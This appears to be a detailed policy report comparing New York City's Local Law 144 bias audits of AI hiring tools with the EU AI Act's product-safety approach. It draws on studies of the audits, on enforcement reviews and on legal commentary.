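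In the pooled data, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, which matched the company's own earlier analysis.

The researchers then analyzed each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. They recorded *adverse impact* only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a standard correction, which reduced the count to 82 (10.6%).

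Those positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions (5.3%), where these applicants sent 14.7% of their applications. If the software had recommended both groups for the affected positions as often as the most-selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

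Grouping similar jobs together did not solve the problem. When the researchers combined results by occupation, almost all the ratios were above 0.8. The exceptions were in architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The study does not directly test New York's audits. The applications came from many countries and were submitted before the law took effect in 2023. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, which the researchers think led them to underestimate the problem. Adverse impact also does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers could not tell whether the models picked good workers, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date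 finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Even so, the study is strong evidence against pooling different jobs. In the city's résumé example, a vendor gathers data from several employers and the auditor appears to combine it. A similar pooled analysis found no adverse impact at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately and note that this may contradict the city's guidance.

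Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and it gave the researchers its data without any power to veto their findings. Its chief executive at the time, Frida Polli, had supported the New York bill in 2020, saying audits would hold algorithms to higher standards. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she had expected the company to be an example of best practice. She added that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. NYCLU had feared something similar, but Bana was giving her impression, and the study did not examine buyers' decisions.

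Bommasani and colleagues also found that some applicants were not recommended for any position they applied for, a problem that comparisons between groups cannot detect. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten, both higher rates than independent decisions would have produced. The software reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who does badly once may be turned down by several employers. New York's audit compares groups of applicants assessed by a single tool and does not track individuals across employers.

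### Decisions outside the software

An audit of the software can also miss what happens before and after the software runs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined a whole hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa. Staff there turn an employer's request into search terms, search a database of job seekers on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist by hand. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022.

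Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but there were gaps within subgroups. Women's shortlisting rate for mid-salary jobs was 0.786 of the men's rate, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, although there were only 285 of them. The process included no one aged 55 or over, a group that made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

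An audit that met only New York's minimum requirements would have missed most of this. It would have no age categories, its only sex categories would be male and female, and it would not have to separate jobs by salary. The missing older candidates would be especially hard to detect, because an impact ratio covers only people in the data. New York's law probably would not apply to this kind of search anyway, because the department excludes scanning résumé banks for people who have not applied for a specific position.

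The Barcelona results cannot show how much of the disparity came from the software. The agency kept no record of why staff chose particular search terms or candidates, and the vendor did not reveal how its matching worked. Galdón-Clavell also had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so some differences may reflect qualifications. She works at Eticas, an AI auditing firm with a commercial interest in broader audits.

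### The case for the audit

Despite its omissions, Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures that most of them would otherwise have kept private. It also gives all vendors the same formulas and categories, where they could previously choose whichever measure of fairness suited them. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, supported the bill partly because it would help employers check vendors' claims. Some of the figures are unflattering, as more than half of the audits Gerchick and colleagues found contain a ratio below 0.8.

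The figures are less comparable than they should be. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the most successful group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The law has also created work for a new profession of bias auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. The department does not license or approve auditors, but it bars anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Some firms that carry out these audits have proposed improvements to the requirements, which suggests that they are learning from the work.

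Researchers can also use the published figures. Gerchick and colleagues combined the audits into an open dataset, with code for adding later audits. The work took six people hundreds of hours, partly because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. A public archive and a standard file format would have saved most of that work, but neither would help with the many employers that publish no audit.

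Several of the audit's weaknesses would be fairly easy to fix. The audit may leave out disability because nobody has a good statistical test for bias against disabled people. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it allows pooling across different jobs, since federal guidelines have treated hiring job by job since 1978. The statute doesn't address pooling, so the department could restrict it by changing its own rule. Setting a passing level or requiring biased tools to be fixed would probably need a new vote by the Council.

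## Who is covered and who checks in New York City

Local Law 144 requires an audit only from employers whose software counts as an automated employment decision tool, and each employer makes that judgement for itself. The statute's phrase "substantially assist or replace" would ordinarily seem to include a program that scores every applicant for a recruiter to consider. The city's rule is narrower. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software counts only if the employer does at least one of these things with its output:

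- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached in another way

The weight test compares the output with each other criterion separately, so a score can meet the test even if it counts for less than half of the outcome. A score that counts for exactly half fails the test if an interview counts for the other half.

### The same software under different duties

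Suppose a bank and a retailer rent the same program, and its score counts for 40% of each hiring decision. The bank divides the other 60% equally between an interview and work experience. Because the score outweighs each of them, the bank needs a yearly audit, a published summary and a notice to applicants. The retailer gives the whole 60% to the interview, which outweighs the score, so it needs none of these, even though a program that underrates Black applicants would do so at both companies.

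The retailer would need an audit if it used the score alone to choose whom to interview, because the rule also covers early screening. But many recruiters may not use fixed weights. Someone who reads a score, a résumé and a cover letter together may not know which mattered most, and nobody outside the company can check.

Wright and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Null Compliance* that an employer's duties therefore depend on how it organises its hiring, even when the software is identical. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) similarly wrote that the definition appears to let employers use a tool without an audit if they stay outside the listed circumstances.

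The rule also covers only programs in which a computer at least partly chooses what information to use and how to weight it. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) points out that this leaves out a formula whose weights a manager set by hand, even if the manager meant to discriminate. Other laws would still forbid the discrimination, but the employer would not have to audit the formula.

### The argument over the definition

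The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered output that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion. The revised draft dropped that word, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC’s Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, thought the revision narrowed the definition slightly (*NYC Postpones Enforcement of AI Bias Law Until April 2023*, 2023). The effect may be larger, because scores may often lead recruiters to modify a judgement without overruling it, for example by moving a low-scoring applicant from the top of a list to the middle.

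Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the revised draft. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it. The department could not have deleted the phrase, because it is in the statute, but it could have defined it more broadly.

The researchers also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Those who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues concluded that the lobbying had narrowed it so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors would earn more from a broader law, and some of the researchers had commented on the draft. Still, successive drafts show that the department removed a word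 that would have brought more employers under the law.

Employers raised practical objections to the law in comments on DCWP's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year, asked for a health care exemption, arguing that waiting ten business days after giving notice would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter complained that recruiters reject people after looking at a résumé for ten seconds, and that nobody audits them. A broader definition of automated tools would not have addressed that complaint, since the law does not require employers to measure bias in decisions that people make without software.

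### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results, the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

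These numbers are surprisingly low for a city where many employers are thought to use hiring software, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such software, or might have correctly decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might have emailed its notices, which the rule allows, or put its documents where the students did not look. It might also be unaware of the law, be using the tool while waiting for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish an unfavourable audit.

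Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not the violations, because they do not know how many employers the law covers. The 18 audits are therefore not evidence of a 5% compliance rate. The rate would be 90% if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, and 9% if it covered 200.

The researchers asked the employers through emails from Consumer Reports. Only 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 may not have used any covered software, so their answers do not show how many relied on the narrow definition. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs to comply with the law. That would protect applicants from bias in the software, though a recruiter making the decision instead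 might also be biased.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it includes few of the low-paid jobs for which companies may screen very large numbers of applicants. A citywide sample might produce a different count, but it would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

### What applicants could find and use

Local Law 144 relies partly on applicants to put pressure on employers. An applicant who reads an unfavourable audit can apply elsewhere, which in theory gives employers a reason to buy fairer software. Wright and colleagues found that this was very hard for applicants to do in practice.

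The students often failed to find anything in half an hour, although they clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audits. Some employers put the documents in a website's footer, others in an FAQ. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. The rest included privacy notices, financial audits and diversity reports. The students had an hour of training and were looking for these documents specifically, so ordinary applicants would probably do worse.

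Some statements were confusing even when students found them. One employer published a bias audit below a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered by the law. Other employers told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. Such a tool can still meet the law's definition if its score outweighs every other factor.

The 18 employers had posted 13 different audits, because some used the same vendor report. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Only three notices described the types of data the software collected. Even an applicant who understood the figures would have little to compare them with, because most employers had published nothing. Employers need not offer another selection process, so applicants can be sure of avoiding the software only if they don't apply.

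### What the auditors saw

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors usually hold the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients handed over little data until early results showed a problem. The same auditor said the city's guidance barely covered how to choose a sample, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that produced excellent results.

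Auditors also described breaches of the rules. Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the department forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. A reader of the published summary might not be able to detect these breaches.

The interviews also contain some evidence of benefits. One auditor said the law had made clients think about responsible AI and change how they discussed it. Several auditors sold wider services, such as help with data management and staff training, to clients who had first come to them for the audit. These are auditors' impressions of their own work, and the study did not measure whether hiring became fairer.

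### Why an employer might prefer the fine

If violations are counted only by day, an employer that illegally uses an unaudited tool every day for a year can be fined up to $1,500 × 365 = $547,500. The first year's maximum is $1,000 less because a first violation has a lower limit. Wright and colleagues considered it unclear whether the city could also count violations separately for each tool, applicant or job posting, which would make the maximum much higher.

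Publishing an audit is also risky for employers because a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case. In a hypothetical case where 200 applicants each won $10,000, the employer would owe $2 million, nearly four times the maximum yearly fine. Wright and colleagues argue that employers therefore have a strong incentive not to publish an audit, or not to find out what it would show.

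A discrimination case can cost an employer less than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The company's software had automatically rejected older applicants. The probability of each cost also matters. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of receiving the full fine, the expected cost is only $5,475 a year.

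Some evidence suggests that employers act on this incentive. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit that contained low ratios, although the employer may have stopped using the tool. Published audits may therefore look better than unpublished ones. But some of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain bad results.

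The risk of federal enforcement may have fallen since. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Private claims continue, including *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case against a vendor of hiring software.

### The Comptroller's audit

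In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the department enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two about hiring software in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). To see why there were so few, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline. Only three of the 12 calls reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's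 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

Better call handling would probably not produce many more complaints. On its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that used a covered tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used software, and even one who suspects it cannot see how much weight the employer gave the score.

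The department reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

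The department drew all 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and publishing an audit made an inspection more likely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations where they were most likely. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer reviews of audits, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully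 investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later disagreed, according to Timko and Schmidt. The department's reply supports the Comptroller's reading, because the department cited a lack of resources and had already reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative.

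### New leadership and an unchanged rule

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, chose a more aggressive commissioner for the department, Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

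So far the department is best known for work on other subjects. Mamdani's first orders to it were about hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Its new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. That is about 240 times the maximum penalty of $547,500 for a year of daily violations under Local Law 144. The department has also settled cases under the city's work-scheduling law, according to Fox Rothschild's *NYC Fast Food and Retail Employers Pay Nearly $2 Million*. Job applicants rarely know how an employer used a score, whereas workers know when their shifts are changed or they are underpaid.

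No fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the department may have dealt with some employers privately. Timko and Schmidt write that the Comptroller found enforcement actions to be rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to check that employers had fixed the problems. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as "quiet", but warned employers that this could change quickly. Levine said in a speech in the autumn that the city would regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

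The City Council has responded mainly with studies and proposals. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which took effect without the mayor's signature, orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring. The city must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself. A pending bill, Introduction 161, would make city agencies report on AI's effects on their staff, according to The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026). Neither measure changes what private employers must do.

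A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 comes closer to addressing the Comptroller's concerns. It would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal and a duty to inform the public. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. The portal would help people who already suspect a violation, but someone would still have to investigate how an employer used its software.

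The department has not amended its rule since it took effect on 5 July 2023. The department could broaden the definition of "substantially assist" without a Council vote, because the three conditions appear only in the rule. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans to amend, by June 2027, the chapter that contains the rule. That chapter covers consumer protection generally, so the changes may not concern hiring software.

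## The EU AI Act: fundamental rights through product-safety procedures

The EU's AI Act places most of the duties for hiring software on the companies that make it, whereas New York City regulates the employers that use it. The Act's approach is similar to EU regulation of toys, lifts and medical devices. The maker has to look for risks, document what it did about them, declare that the software complies and give it the CE mark used on those products. One of the Act's aims is a high level of protection for fundamental rights, but legal scholars disagree about how much protection a product-safety procedure can provide.

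### A market power used to protect rights

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not extend the EU's powers. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows laws against discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but every government has to agree to them. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better. These laws need only the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments.

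The AI Act rests chiefly on Article 114. Smuha's introduction to the published text, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025), describes two motives for the Act: existing law did not fully cover some risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that governments would write their own AI rules and split the market. The recitals cite the second motive to justify using Article 114. Article 16, a separate power over personal data, supports only the restrictions on certain police uses, such as remote facial recognition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, rests on Article 114 alone.

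This legal basis limits what member states can add. According to the first recital, the Act prevents them from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. A country that found the rules for hiring software too weak could not simply impose stricter design rules on vendors. It would have more freedom to regulate employers, because the Act permits national laws more favourable to workers.

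Article 114 requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes laws on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, but this list does not include fundamental rights. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marušić argues that the article's use has nevertheless changed from facilitating trade to building a regulated market in which protecting rights is one of the objectives.

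The Act protects some rights by banning certain uses of AI outright. For example, companies may not use AI to recognise people's emotions at work, with narrow exceptions. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even this ban includes a product-safety test. If a system's maker did not intend it to make such images, selling it is illegal only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards.

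But most of the Act's text on rights concerns high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they follow a procedure. Some are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The others stand alone and, as Smuha notes, mainly threaten fundamental rights. Hiring software is in this second group, but it goes through a procedure the EU designed for physical goods.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

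Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job advertisement and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. Under the Act, the company is the *provider* and an employer that uses the software is a *deployer*. The duties described here start in December 2027. Tools already on sale by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

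The provider first has to work out whether its software is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, which covers software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. On its *Employment* page, the European Commission explains that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. One example that the Commission treats as high-risk is very close to the imagined tool. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the software searches databases and generates a shortlist.

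A provider can escape this classification if its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review
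- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. A program that scores candidates would almost certainly count, but one that only converts CVs into a standard format probably would not. Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't help the provider much. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until July 2026, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

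The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), it must write an assessment before selling the system, explaining which condition applies, why it applies, and why the system does no profiling. Authorities can ask to see this document, but nobody has to approve it. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council kept this duty but shortened the entry, which still shows the public which condition the provider relies on but no longer has to summarize the provider's grounds.

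This is still an improvement on New York, where an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to leave a record. The EU's classification also depends on what the provider intends the software to do, so it would be the same for a bank and a retailer that gave the score different weights. But a provider that wrongly believes its product is outside Annex III altogether has nothing to register, so the database would not reveal the mistake.

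If the tool is high-risk, the provider must run a risk management system as long as the tool is in use. Suppose the provider discovers that the software ranks people with employment gaps low, which disadvantages women who took time off to raise children. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by removing dates from the data. It must then add other controls where appropriate and warn employers about the remaining risk. It must also test the software against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.

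The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges it or on what scale. In practice the provider decides, and an authority might later disagree. The provider has to consider only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an employer advertises a job where few older people will see it, the provider probably does not have to address the resulting absence of older candidates.

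The provider must also train and test the software on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, according to the law firm CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers*. It must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Even accurate records of past hiring can contain such biases.

Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU law generally forbids companies to process. The Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to employers and other deployers, and to makers of systems that are not high-risk. For them it is only a permission, so an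 employer may use sensitive data to check how a hiring tool treats its own applicants but need not. Unlike New York's law, the Act does not require anyone to publish selection rates.

The provider must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and override it. The employer must assign this oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. That person could comply by checking the shortlist carefully, and the Act does not specifically require anyone to read the CVs that the software left out.

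All of this goes into a technical file, which covers the tool's purpose, design, data, tests and risk management. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form. The file is for the authorities and is not public.

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedure for every area in Annex III except biometrics as "internal control", which involves no outside body. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical file to assess whether the tool complies, and verifies its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale. New York is stricter in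 requiring an independent auditor, although that auditor only has to calculate ratios.

Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark in digital form and registers the tool. The provider can then sell it in all 27 EU countries, but must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and described it in the original file. National authorities normally supervise the provider, but under the 2026 amendment the Commission's AI Office does so if the same company made both the tool and the general-purpose AI model it is built on.

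### How a right becomes an engineering clause

The provider of the CV tool has to decide what risk of discrimination is acceptable, and the Act gives it very little guidance. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the rest. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, when its "New Approach" limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, as the European Ombudsman has described.

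Three European organisations outside the EU's institutions, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write harmonised standards. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, civil society and universities. According to the European Commission, experts apply through their national standards body. Most of these standards are late, but the Commission can adopt its own *common specifications* instead, subject to the conditions on its *Article 41* page.

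Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe three levels at which people specify a legal requirement: legislation, then standards and similar instruments, then software requirements and tests. The duty to keep risks to rights acceptable might go through them like this (the details are invented):

| Level | What it might require of the CV tool |
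|---|---|
| Legislation | The remaining risk to fundamental rights is acceptable |
| Standard | The provider writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, names a person to approve them and repeats its tests after every update |
| Technical test | On 10,000 past applications, the tool shortlists women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men |

Each row is easier to check than the one above it but further from the right itself. An engineer can set a safe temperature for a toaster handle because hands burn at about the same temperature everywhere. Whether a practice discriminates depends on its context. In EU equality law, a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A strength test might be justified for firefighters but not for receptionists, even if it produced the same ratio for both.

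A standards committee could choose a number, which would be wrong for some jobs, or require only a process for choosing one, which would leave the judgement to the provider. Both are substitution, because the provider would show that it had passed a test or followed a process, not that the tool treated applicants lawfully. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see some value in leaving the requirements open for a while. They argue that some legal uncertainty lets companies, authorities and others negotiate what the requirements should mean, and that fixing the answers too early would stop them learning.

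Following a standard is voluntary, and a provider can try to show compliance in another way. The maker of a CV tool assesses its own compliance either way, so following a standard would mainly help in a dispute, because an authority would have to overcome the legal presumption that the tool complies. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so an employer could still lose a discrimination case over a tool with a CE mark.

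### Which employers must assess the effect on rights

One step in the Act is explicitly about fundamental rights, and most private employers can skip it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, three kinds of deployers must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system:

- public bodies
- private companies that provide public services
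- companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or the risk and price of their life or health insurance

A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that bought the same tool would not, even if it rejected far more people. The chain might have a separate duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

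The council would describe how it planned to use the tool, how often and for how long. It would identify the groups the tool was likely to affect and the specific risks to them. It would also describe its human oversight and what it would do if something went wrong, including how people could complain. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the council must give up the tool, and the authority does not have to approve the assessment. In similar cases, the council can reuse an old assessment or rely on one by the provider. The 2026 amendment also lets it refer to, or copy from, its data protection assessment.

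*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states can demand more rigorous scrutiny before a public body uses a system. It contrasts this with providers' duties, which the Act harmonises fully and mainly for the sake of the market.

### What a rejected applicant can do

An employer that uses the CV tool to make or assist decisions about applicants must tell them so. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a rejected applicant can then obtain from the employer, rather than the tool's provider, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the applicant considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

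BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, had called for the right to an explanation in Article 86 and takes some credit for it in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026). BEUC argues that the explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the practical effect to be limited, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains a similar one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. It probably adds most for decisions that a person makes with the help of a score, since the GDPR's rules concentrate on fully automated ones. An applicant has no right under Article 86 if the tool is validly exempt from the high-risk category.

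Even a good explanation might not reveal discrimination. An applicant could learn that the software ranked her 212th because she lacked recent experience, without learning that it ranked mothers lower in general. She would need figures on other applicants to discover that, and Article 86 does not mention such figures.

She can also complain. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can go to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint for three months.

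The Act gives people no claim for compensation when an AI system discriminates against them. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A new directive on product liability covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone.

She would have to seek compensation under older laws, mainly equality law or the GDPR. A 2012 case shows how difficult this can be. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She suspected discrimination and wanted to know whom the company had hired. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, although a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose it as one sign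 of possible discrimination.

Equality bodies, which are public bodies that help victims of discrimination, may be able to do more than an individual. Under Article 77 of the Act, those that supervise or enforce equality law can get access to the technical file if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to ask the market surveillance authority for it, and the authority must obtain the documents from the provider if necessary. They can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

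### The dispute over product law

In 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the first draft of the Act would leave much of the real rule-making to private standards organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. They also objected that the draft gave people harmed by AI no way to complain, and warned that harmonisation might prevent countries from passing stricter laws. Legislators later added a right to complain, a right to an explanation and a fundamental rights assessment, but kept the reliance on standards.

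Smuha and the legal scholar Karen Yeung criticised the final text more broadly. They argue that many of its central provisions hand important regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or means of redress, so the Act may deliver much less than it promises. The CV tool supports their first point, since its provider makes all the main judgements itself. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly describes the risk rules as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The post presents the Act as a device for coordinating 27 legal systems and does not dismiss it for taking this approach.

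In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that product safety and fundamental rights are separate legal traditions with different structures, and that combining them can fail if the law ignores those differences. For example, a product regulator can accept a small remaining risk across a million users, while a rights claim concerns whether the harm to one person was justified. In an earlier version of the article, Almada and Petit compared the Act to a musical medley and warned that it might provide too little of both product safety and rights protection.

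Defenders of the product approach can point out that it works before anyone is harmed. Equality law mostly depends on a victim who suspects discrimination and is willing to sue. A single vendor may screen applicants for more than a hundred employers, as pymetrics did. If that vendor removes a flaw before selling its software, it protects many people who would never have gone to court. The argument is good when a provider can find a flaw and wants to fix it. It is weaker when fixing the flaw would make the tool less attractive to employers, because the provider then has a reason to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

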